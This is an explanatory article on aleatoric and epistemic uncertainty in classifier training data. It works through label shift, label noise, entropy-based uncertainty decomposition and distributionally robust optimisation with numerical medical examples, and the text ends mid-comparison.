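# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about training distributions: class proportions, label noise and robust learning

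## What is uncertain about a training distribution?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or card payments into honest and fraudulent. In supervised learning, an algorithm picks the rule using labelled examples. The standard theory treats those examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and assumes that the cases the classifier is used on come from the same distribution. In practice, this assumption often fails. The share of each class in the training data may differ from its share in the clinic or the bank, and some training labels may be wrong. The people who deploy the classifier may have little idea how large either discrepancy is. Robust learning is the study of training methods that keep the classifier's errors tolerable despite these problems.

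### Risk and the joint distribution

Let x stand for an input and y for its true class. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two in some population, say the patients of one hospital over one year. A loss function puts a price on each prediction; the simplest, 0-1 loss, charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The *risk* of a classifier h is its expected loss under P:

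R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)], where (x, y) follows P.

With 0-1 loss, the risk is simply the error rate.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, because P is unknown. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, describe the usual substitute, the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss over the N training examples. In *empirical risk minimisation*, the algorithm chooses the rule with the lowest empirical risk from the family of rules it searches. With enough data and a rich enough family, the chosen rule comes close to the best possible rule, as measured on the distribution that produced the training examples.

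Even the best rule usually makes mistakes. Two patients may have X-rays that look identical, and only one of them may have pneumonia. For such an X-ray, a rule can only pick the class with the smaller expected loss. A classifier that does this for every input attains the *Bayes risk*, the lowest risk that any classifier can reach under a given distribution. *A Theory of Feature Learning* (2015) defines it more generally as the infimum of the expected loss over all available actions. Better training cannot reduce the risk below this level, but a more informative input, such as a blood test alongside the X-ray, may lower the Bayes risk itself.

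### Two ways to split the distribution

The joint distribution factors in two ways, and both are always valid:

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The top line combines the class proportions P(y), also called class priors, with the distribution of inputs within each class. The bottom line combines how common each input is with the probability of each class for that input. The two lines are interchangeable as descriptions of one fixed population, but not when the population changes, because a real change often alters one factor in a line and leaves the other the same.

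*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but far more people have it.

In *covariate shift*, conversely, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe software that outlines prostate tumours on MRI scans and is trained mostly on younger men but used clinically on older men. Older prostates differ in size and appearance, so the scans differ, but a radiologist would still draw the same outline on any given scan.

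Under covariate shift, a classifier that had the right P(y | x) before the shift still has it afterwards. Problems arise when the model was too simple to fit P(y | x) everywhere, or when the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. Label shift can make even a perfect estimate of P(y | x) wrong. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a cough is the only input. To use invented numbers, if a cough is ten times as common among people with pneumonia as among people without it, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten for every patient who coughs. A coughing patient then has roughly a 1% chance of having the disease at a prevalence of 0.1%, and about a 34% chance at 5%. If the input completely determines the class, however, P(y | x) is always 0 or 1 and does not change with prevalence. In that case, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes,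 the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold.

Which assumption fits a problem depends largely on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural model for diagnosis. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the picture before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so with biopsy labels the disease is the cause and the picture the effect. The edit might well change a doctor's verdict of "suspicious" based on the photograph, because the picture is then a cause of the label. The same photographs can therefore belong to either kind of problem, depending on where the labels came from.

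Class proportions can also be wrong for reasons other than epidemics. Castro and colleagues note that hospital admission, trial recruitment and deliberate rebalancing of the training set all select cases by their class, which has the same effect as label shift. Image-recognition systems are commonly trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, as Lipton and colleagues observe, although real classes are rarely equally common. In fraud detection, the proportions keep changing. Provost and Fawcett write in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that the amount of fraud changes monthly.

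### Wrong labels

*Label noise* is a random process that replaces some true labels with wrong ones. In the formal definition in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), the noise leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, but the probability of the recorded label given the input differs from that of the true label. The true label may already be uncertain given the input, and the labelling process adds further uncertainty.

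Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, cite a check of 504 images drawn at random from a collection of clinical skin photographs. A board-certified dermatologist judged 3.4% of them mislabelled. Only 69.0% clearly showed the labelled condition, and another 19.2% might have shown it but needed further tests to confirm it. The 3.4% therefore excludes a much larger group of doubtful cases.

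The *noise rate* of a class is the probability that an example of that class has the wrong label. With more than two classes, the rates form a transition matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i has label j. Gala shows a matrix in which examples from each of five classes keep their correct label with probability 0.8 and receive each of the other four labels with probability 0.05. In another, pictures of docks are labeled "rock" 40% of the time and pictures of rocks are always labeled correctly. Real noise also tends to vary within a class, since a blurred or cropped image is mislabeled more often than a sharp one, and no single matrix can express that variation.

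Label noise also changes the class proportions. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the records miss 20% of the ill and mark 5% of the healthy as ill, the data will show 80 + 45 = 125 ill patients, more than a third of whom are healthy. Someone relying on these records would overestimate the prevalence, and would also get a false picture of what illness looks like because the "ill" group includes healthy patients. Label shift, by contrast, leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged.

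### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains even when its distribution is known. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing which distribution is the true one, and more information can in principle remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look up only the word. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from little data.

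Suppose the doctors in the pneumonia clinic know that the prevalence this week is 5%. They still cannot tell whether the next patient is ill, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. If they do not know whether the prevalence is 5% or 10%, that uncertainty is epistemic, and enough laboratory tests would resolve it. The same distinction applies to label noise. Once the noise rate is known, the remaining uncertainty about whether a clerk mislabelled a particular record is aleatoric. Uncertainty about the noise rate itself is epistemic, because somebody could find out the rate, at least with a set of verified labels to compare against. These are the standard definitions, though researchers dispute how cleanly the two kinds can be separated.

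### Two classifiers and one unknown proportion

Suppose a clinic has to choose between two classifiers for the same disease. Classifier A errs on 5% of healthy patients and 30% of ill ones. Classifier B errs on 15% of each. These are *class-conditional errors*, the error rates on examples of one class at a time. The overall error is their average, weighted by the class proportions:

R = P(class 1) · R₁ + P(class 2) · R₂ + …

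If a share p of patients are ill, A's error is 0.05(1 − p) + 0.30p, or 0.05 + 0.25p. B's error is 0.15 for every p. The table adds a third rule that classifies every patient as healthy, so its error is p.

| Share of ill patients (p) | Error of A | Error of B | Error of "everyone is healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 15% | 50% |
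| 1 | 30% | 15% | 100% |

A is twice as good as B in a population where 10% of patients are ill, but worse than B where 50% are ill. The two are equally good when 40% are ill (p = 0.4).

A's class-conditional errors stay the same when p changes, provided that P(x | y) does not. A fixed classifier's output depends on the true class only through the input x, so if P(x | y) is unchanged, the probability of each output within each class is unchanged too. Lipton and colleagues prove this as a short lemma. Under label shift, the risk of a fixed classifier is therefore a linear function of the class proportions. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) uses this fact as the starting point for its method.

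Ordinary training tends to produce classifiers like A, because the empirical risk is also a weighted sum and getting the common class right reduces it most. *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning* (Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre, 2021) describes this as typical of classifiers on unbalanced data, and gives the example of a heart-disease study in which 15% of 3,658 patients fell ill within ten years. A and B could be the same model with different thresholds. Many classifiers output a score, and moving the threshold on that score reduces errors on one class but increases them on the other. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that each threshold corresponds to its own straight line on a *cost curve*, which plots expected loss against a quantity that combines class proportions with the costs of the two mistakes.

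Lines also cross in real data. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, plotted two decision trees for a Japanese credit-screening data set, one built by the C4.5 algorithm and the other with a single level of branching. The C4.5 tree did better up to about 0.45 on the horizontal axis, where the lines crossed, and the one-level tree did better beyond it.

If missing an ill patient is twice as bad as a false alarm, A and B perform equally well at p = 0.25 instead of 0.4, so a clinic has to know both how bad each error is and what proportion of its patients are ill before it can choose. If the two errors are equally bad, the useless third rule beats A whenever fewer than one patient in fifteen is ill. Provost and Fawcett give an extreme example in which healthy cases outnumber the others 999 to 1 and a rule that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

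### What a test error takes for granted

An average test error therefore always depends on a distribution. A's error of 7.5% is for a population in which 10% are ill. Testing A on ten times as many patients from that population would estimate this error more precisely, but a hospital with 50% ill patients could not learn from the result how common illness is on its own wards. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that in many, perhaps most, real problems the training examples are not random draws from the population in which the classifier will be used. He concludes that the small differences by which researchers rank classifiers may disappear in use. Holte agrees in general but replies that unknown proportions are the manageable part of the problem, since a plot like his covers all possible proportions at once. Another response is to train for the worst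 proportions that might occur instead of the average.

The presupposition also covers the test labels. With the noise rates of the earlier example and 10% of patients truly ill, a perfect classifier would disagree with 6.5% of the records, so its apparent error would be nearly as high as A's real error.

When the two class-conditional errors are reported separately, readers don't have to rely on the tester's value of p. They still have to assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that test this assumption. The study ran a classifier of breast lesions developed at Duke University, with its threshold fixed, on mammograms from Emory University. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 in the Duke test set and 27 of 103 at Emory. At Duke the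 model raised false alarms on 18 of 42 benign cases and missed 6 of 36 malignant ones. If only the class proportions had changed, those rates would imply an error of about 36% at Emory. The actual error was 64%, because false alarms rose to 65 of 76 benign cases, while missed cancers fell to 1 of 27. The samples are small, but a rise in false alarms from 43% to 86% is hard to attribute to chance. Moffett and colleagues list several other differences between the sites, including the scanners used. About four-fifths of the Duke images came from GE scanners, and every Emory image came from a Hologic one.

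## Which of this uncertainty is aleatoric and which is epistemic?

Most doubts about training data are easy to classify once it is clear what is already known. In the earlier example of faulty clinic records, 80 of every 125 patients recorded as ill really were ill. Someone who knows the prevalence and the noise rates can therefore calculate that a given "ill" record has a 64% chance of being right. Without that knowledge, they would be unsure of the 64% figure as well as the record. The table classifies these and other doubts.

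| Question | Already known | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the next patient ill? | The class proportions | Aleatoric | Diagnosing that patient |
| What share of patients at a new hospital are ill? | The share at the old hospital | Epistemic | Diagnosing a sample of the new patients |
| Is this label wrong? | The noise rates | Aleatoric | Re-examining that case |
| How often are labels wrong? | The recorded labels | Epistemic | Checking a sample of labels |
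| Which rule in a given family has the lowest risk? | A finite training sample | Epistemic | More examples from the same population |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that nobody can reduce, because a biopsy would settle whether the next patient is ill.

### Reducible by what?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the two kinds by whether additional information can reduce the uncertainty, but they admit that what counts as additional information is not always clear. More examples of the same kind clearly count. But suppose the learner can also add a second input, and two classes that overlapped on the first input are separable on both together. The aleatoric uncertainty from the overlap then disappears, while epistemic uncertainty grows because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

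They conclude that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the inputs, the outcomes, the family of rules and the distribution. In support, they quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote in 2009 that an uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. On this view, calling an uncertainty aleatoric means deciding that the model will not try to explain it.

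Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show how the choice of inputs moves uncertainty from one kind to the other. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, Var(y | x), and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. If z is a relevant fact that nobody recorded, then

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z)] + E[(E[y | x, z] − E[y | x])²],

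where the outer averages run over z for the given x. To use invented numbers, suppose that half the patients with a certain X-ray carry a gene variant. Carriers are ill with probability 90% and the others with probability 10%. A clinic without a gene test sees a 50% chance of illness and a variance of 0.25. With the test, the variance falls to 0.09. The remaining 0.16 is aleatoric for the clinic that cannot test and epistemic for the clinic that can, although their patients are the same.

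This relativity has a limit in quantum mechanics. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, agree that a die roll is random only for someone who does not track the die's motion, but point out that in the standard theory no further variable would predict when an atom will decay. This limit hardly matters for class proportions and labels, because a patient's illness and a clerk's labelling error both have causes that somebody could, in principle, have recorded.

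Gruber and colleagues argue that some sources of uncertainty do not divide cleanly into aleatoric and epistemic. One example is occupation coding, in which experts read survey respondents' descriptions of their jobs and assign each a category. Experts from different institutes chose the same category 57% of the time. Two experts from the same institute agreed about 71% of the time at one institute and 84% at another, partly because each institute has its own unwritten rules. If the labels are pooled without the institutes' names, the disagreement looks like random noise, but an analyst who has the names can model part of it as a stable difference between institutes. A classifier trained on one institute's labels may also fail at another, however many labels the first one supplies. Defining epistemic uncertainty as everything that is not aleatoric would cover this case, but Gruber and colleagues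 also make the stronger objection that a category defined by what is left over is too vague to be of much use.

Another response is to classify uncertainty along two axes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, credits a 2023 survey of text generation by Baan and colleagues with observing that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility are separate axes. Haußmann and colleagues propose a similar scheme. Their first axis separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which persists until someone corrects an assumption or a measurement. Their second axis separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about the share of ill patients at a new hospital is both epistemic and systematic, because more records from the old hospital do not reduce it.

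### Why more noisy labels may not reveal the noise rate

Uncertainty about a noise rate can be just as hard to reduce. Suppose a clinic's only input is a blood test, and its records list 74% of test-positive patients and 10% of test-negative patients as ill. The records may be correct. Alternatively, 80% of the positives and none of the negatives may be ill, with clerks flipping one label in ten at random. Among the positives, 72% would then be ill and correctly recorded, and 2% would be healthy but recorded as ill, for a total of 74%. Among the negatives, the flips alone would produce the 10%.

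A million more records would give very precise estimates of the two percentages, but they could not show which explanation is right, because both predict exactly the same percentages. A single biopsy of a test-negative patient listed as ill could, since that patient is ill if the records are correct and healthy if clerks flip labels. Noisy records alone can reveal the rate of flipped labels only under extra assumptions, such as that test-negative patients are never ill.

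Gruber and colleagues give the general formula for two classes. At any input, the recorded share of a class equals the true share, plus the share of cases wrongly put into the class, minus the share wrongly left out. For the test-positive patients, that is 80 + 2 − 8 = 74%. A larger sample reduces the sampling error around 74% but not the six-point gap from the true share. When the flip rates are equal, the two labeling errors cancel only if both classes are equally likely at that input, and the gap widens as the classes become less balanced.

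### Can epistemic uncertainty be irreducible?

Young bases a general argument on a case with the same structure. Inputs come from two regions, but every training example comes from region 0, where each label is a fair coin flip. A single, separate hidden coin flip determines every label in region 1, and the task is to predict one of those labels.

Someone who knew how the hidden coin had landed would have no doubt about the answer, so the uncertainty is not aleatoric. No amount of training data reduces it, because labels in region 0 carry no information about the hidden coin, but a single label from region 1 removes it completely. In a widely cited definition, Kendall and Gal (2017) describe epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". If "data" means more draws from the training distribution, the uncertainty about region 1 is not epistemic under this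 definition. But epistemic uncertainty is usually measured as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the hidden fact, and by that measure, all of it is epistemic. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure.

Young's remedy is to say which data one has in mind, and this produces three categories:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the hidden fact is known;
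- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

The difference between the two kinds of epistemic uncertainty can be large. In a noisier version of the problem, labels in region 1 match the hidden coin 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) no matter how many labels come from region 0. By Young's bound, ten labels from region 1 reduce it to at most 0.006 nats on average.

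One could object that "reducible" was always meant to include any data that somebody could collect, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman do write that additional information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle". Young replies that this concedes the point, since reducibility then depends on which data are allowed, and that practice follows the stricter reading anyway. Some active-learning systems, which choose the examples to label next, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more samples from the training distribution, and some researchers validate an uncertainty measure by showing that it falls as the training set grows.

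The reply is a sound objection to those practices but does not support the paper's title. In Young's main example, some observation does remove the epistemic uncertainty, and Young accepts that the definition and the measure coincide if data of any kind are allowed. The example also relies on a query from a region with probability zero under the training distribution. The region does not affect a classifier's risk under that distribution, so it can be left out of a theory of that risk alone. But it matters to anyone who moves a classifier to a new hospital, and for them Young's third category is the useful part of the argument. The clinic with the blood test needs biopsies, and a hospital needs to diagnose some of its own patients to learn its own prevalence.

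Young adds a puzzle in which new information changes the kind of uncertainty without changing the amount. Someone tosses two fair coins, and we want to know how the second landed. Knowing how the first landed would not help, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric with respect to the first coin. If we then learn only whether the coins match, we are as uncertain about the second as before, but knowing the first would now reveal it, so the usual measure classifies all the uncertainty as epistemic.

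### Measuring the two kinds with entropy

The usual measure comes from splitting an entropy. The entropy of a set of class probabilities p₁, p₂, … is H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one class is certain and highest when all are equally likely. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a model has to supply several sets of probabilities for the same input. They may come from an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained networks, or from a Bayesian network, which keeps a distribution over its weights and can draw many versions of itself. Then

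H(average of the predictions) = average of H(each prediction) + remainder.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, called the mutual information, is the epistemic part. The mutual information grows as the predictions disagree more. The four cases below each have two equally weighted predictions, with uncertainties in nats.

| Predicted chances of illness | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
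|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1% and 34% | 0.464 | 0.349 | 0.115 |

The last row is for the coughing patient from the earlier pneumonia example, if the prevalence is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Knowing the prevalence would remove about a quarter of the uncertainty about that patient.

The formula is correct, but its results are only as good as the predictions it uses. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, whereas parts that measured different things would be only weakly correlated. Some correlation is genuine, because ambiguous images are under-represented in ImageNet, so models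 also know less about them. The researchers estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, although they used a different decomposition to do so. When they paired two unrelated estimators, one designed to detect unfamiliar images and the other taken from an ordinary network's predictions, the correlation was only 0.15.

Young found a more extreme failure by training ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy two-region problem, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. In an ensemble that represented this uncertainty correctly, half the members would predict 10% and half 90%. Training instead pushes every member towards 50%, because that forecast has the lowest average loss when the hidden coin is unknown. Measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, so the formula classifies nearly all of the uncertainty as chance. Agreement within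 an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that nothing important remains unknown.

### Adding label noise on purpose

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, tested whether measured epistemic uncertainty stays constant when only the labels get noisier. They used two ten-class datasets, Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles). They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, retrained Bayesian networks at each noise level and measured both kinds of uncertainty on test images. Their main statistic is the percentage change in epistemic uncertainty divided by the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty. They treat zero as perfect separation and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

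The table shows this ratio when mutual information is the epistemic measure. The first two columns of results are for networks trained from scratch. For the last two columns, Toure and Stephens kept a pre-trained image network fixed and trained only a Bayesian final layer. The low-rank versions restrict how the uncertain weights can vary, unlike the full-rank version.

| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, from scratch, low-rank | CIFAR-10, from scratch, low-rank | CIFAR-10, pre-trained, low-rank | CIFAR-10, pre-trained, full-rank |
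|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.344 | 0.145 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.077 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.832 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 | 0.026 |

Toure and Stephens conclude that the training regime causes the contamination, and suggest that it also explains part of the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found, since that benchmark started from pre-trained networks. Their results only partly support this. The from-scratch CIFAR-10 network was small and had a different architecture from the pre-trained one, so the training regime was not the only difference between them. With the same pre-trained network, a full-rank final layer brought the ratio below 0.3 at every noise level except 10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, even the low-rank final layer gave ratios from 0.373 down to 0.052.

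Epistemic uncertainty can also rise substantially while the ratio stays small. For the full-rank model, it rose from 0.039 nats without added noise to 0.072 at 50% noise, an increase of about 85%. The ratio was still only 0.026, because aleatoric uncertainty had risen roughly thirtyfold. In the low-rank pre-trained model, epistemic uncertainty rose about tenfold, from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats.

Zero is a doubtful target in any case, because noise makes each label less informative and so increases epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a clinic estimates its prevalence from 1,000 patients, of whom about 10% are ill. With correct labels, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. If clerks flip 20% of the labels at random, and the clinic knows this and corrects for it, the standard error rises to about 2.3 points. The clinic is less certain of its prevalence even though the flips are random and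 their rate is known. Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must be correlated to some degree. An epistemic measure that barely changes when half the labels are random may therefore be too insensitive, but the experiment has no independent figure for how much it should have changed.

### Averaging over chance, choosing under ignorance

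For a single forced decision, the distinction may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue that someone who must act now can combine all the uncertainty into one probability and minimise the expected loss. The distinction does matter when the decision-maker can wait, decline to predict or collect data, because data can reduce only the epistemic part. It also matters to anyone who has no good basis for the probabilities needed to calculate the expected loss.

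*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes the second problem, in which there is no definite expected cost to calculate because the distribution of outcomes is itself unknown. For example, classifier A from the earlier comparison errs more often on ill patients than on healthy ones. If 10% of patients are ill, A will make about 75 errors in 1,000 cases, and chance will typically change that number by about eight. If 70% are ill, A will make about 225. Chance variation largely averages out over many patients, but the error from a wrong belief about the proportion does not, because the same belief applies to all of them.

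Suppose the clinic knows only that the proportion is either 10% or 70%. Classifier B, which has the same error rate on ill and healthy patients, makes about 150 errors in 1,000 cases either way. Classifier A has the lower expected error if the clinic thinks 10% is more likely, and B has the lower error in the worst case. The clinic can't determine from the class-conditional errors whether to compare expected or worst-case error. It has to adopt a rule for acting under ignorance, and Varshney and Alemzadeh name unknown class proportions and label noise as two problems for which training can include such a rule.

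## How does doubt about a distribution become a training objective?

Suppose a clinic has to choose a classifier, but its doctors are sure only that between 5% and 50% of its patients are ill. To turn that knowledge into a training objective, someone has to specify which distributions are possible, then decide how to combine a classifier's risks under all of them into one number to minimise. Either decision can change the choice between classifiers A and B from the earlier comparison.

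### Writing the doubt down

One way to represent this doubt is a probability distribution over distributions, called a *second-order distribution*. The clinic might treat every share between 5% and 50% as equally likely, or it might use a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes, to make shares near 10% more likely than shares near 50%. Either way, someone has to decide how plausible each share is, and records from another hospital rarely contain that information.

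The alternative is to specify a set of possible distributions without weighting them, called an *ambiguity set*. It is also a *credal set* if it represents somebody's beliefs and is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) trains a model to minimise its highest risk over an ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a vendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

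The simplest ambiguity set for class proportions is an interval for each class, such as 5% to 50% for ill patients. It contains exactly the label shifts within those limits, so it excludes a change of scanner like the one between Duke and Emory.

Intervals can also describe doubt about noise rates. In the earlier example of faulty records, 125 of 1,000 patients appear as ill. If the records miss a share m of the ill and mark a share f of the healthy as ill, the true share of ill patients is

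p = (0.125 − f) / (1 − m − f).

With m = 20% and f = 5%, p is 10%. If the clinic knows only that m is between 10% and 30% and f is between 2% and 8%, p could be anywhere from 5.5% to 15.4%. The share of healthy patients among the records labelled "ill" also depends on the two rates. The set still excludes noise that varies within a class.

A hospital group may have good data from a few sites but not know which of them a new site will resemble. A natural set of candidate distributions is the *convex hull* of the site distributions P₁, …, Pₖ, which contains every mixture w₁P₁ + … + wₖPₖ whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A classifier's risk under a mixture is the weighted average of its risks at the sites, so its worst-case risk over the hull equals its highest risk at any one site. The hull excludes any population that is not a mixture of the known sites, such as patients imaged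 on a scanner that no site has used.

*Huber contamination*, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, requires less knowledge of what might go wrong. The set contains every distribution (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where P₀ is a reference distribution and Q is arbitrary. Up to a fraction ε of patients may be of any kind, but no group of patients can lose more than a fraction ε of its original share. The same formula can describe training data in which a fraction ε of the records are junk. The training distribution is then the contaminated mixture, and P₀ is the unknown clean distribution. No group's share of the clean distribution can exceed 1/(1 − ε) times its share of the training data.

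Other sets are *balls*, which contain every distribution within distance r of a reference distribution P̂. The reference is usually the empirical distribution, which gives equal probability to each training example and none to anything else. The measure of distance varies from one kind of ball to another.

- *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A ball of radius 0.05 allows the probability of any event to change by at most five percentage points, so a disease that affects 3% of patients could vanish. Huber's set with ε = 0.05 lies inside this ball, but would not let the disease vanish.
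- The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of Q from P̂ is E_Q[log(Q/P̂)], the average under Q of the log ratio of their probabilities. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to cases that are impossible under P̂.
- The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, like moving a pile of sand. Work here means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

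A KL ball around an empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the training examples. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that this leaves out too many relevant distributions. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include unseen inputs close to the training inputs. Using one requires choosing a distance between inputs and a distance κ between examples that differ only in their label. A ball of radius r then allows class proportions to change by at most r/κ. If κ is infinite, the proportions cannot change, and the ball gives no protection against label shift.

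The choice of radius matters as much as the choice of distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the empirical distribution, so training reduces to minimising the sample average. If the radius is large enough, the ball also contains distributions that put all probability on a single case, however unlikely.

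Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) show in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* that a Wasserstein ball can quickly become too broad. They trained a robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast-cancer data set and gradually increased the radius. The model's predictions moved to 50% for every patient long before the ball reached the test distribution. The radius that gave the best predictions on the test set was only about 1% of the distance to that distribution. A ball of that size did not contain the test distribution, so the worst-case risk over the ball gave no guarantee about the risk on the test distribution.

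To remedy this, they added constraints that kept only the distributions in the ball whose class proportions fell within stated intervals and whose inputs matched a large unlabelled sample. On 14 real data sets, this often produced useful classifiers with informative guarantees where the plain ball produced neither. The method requires unlabelled examples from the population in which the classifier will be used.

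Summary statistics can also define a set of distributions. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) considers every within-class distribution with a given mean and covariance. Guarding against all of them can be very conservative. If a straight decision boundary lies two standard deviations from a class's mean, up to 20% of the class could fall on the wrong side by Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, compared with 2.3% under a normal distribution. As Kuhn and colleagues observe, very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets contain implausible distributions that plenty of data would rule out.

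### Four objectives and two classifiers

Classifier A has an error of 0.05 + 0.25p, where p is the share of patients who are ill. Classifier B has an error of 0.15 for every p. The table compares them for a clinic where p is between 0.05 and 0.50.

| Objective | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, with all shares equally likely | 11.9% | 15% | A |
| Worst-case risk | 17.5% | 15% | B |
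| Worst-case regret | 2.5 points | 8.75 points | A |
| Average risk, if worst-case risk may not exceed 16% | Ruled out | 15% | B |

The average share in this range is 27.5%. A's error at that share is 11.9%, which is also its average error over the range because risk is linear in the class proportions. More generally, averaging a fixed classifier's risk over any second-order distribution gives its risk under the average distribution. A clinic that minimises average risk therefore chooses the same classifier as one that is certain of a 27.5% share. The spread of the second-order distribution makes no difference if the mean stays the same.

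*Worst-case risk* is the highest risk over all distributions P in the set, sup R_P(h). For A, this is the error at a share of 50%. If the clinic knew nothing about the share, the worst case would be the larger of the two class-conditional errors, because the overall error is a weighted average of the two and cannot exceed the larger one. For A, that would be 30%.

*Regret* is the gap between a classifier's risk and the lowest risk reachable under the same distribution. In the table, the only alternatives are A and B. A's largest regret is at a share of 50%, where B's error is 2.5 points lower. B's largest regret is at a share of 5%, where A has the lower error, 6.25%. Minimising worst-case regret means choosing the classifier whose largest regret is smallest.

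Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue for regret over worst-case risk, which they say does not distinguish bad predictions from hard problems. In their example, only two predictions of a number are available, and the loss is the squared error. The number is always 0.1 under one possible distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability under the other.

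| Prediction | Risk if always 0.1 | Risk if 0 or 1 at random | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

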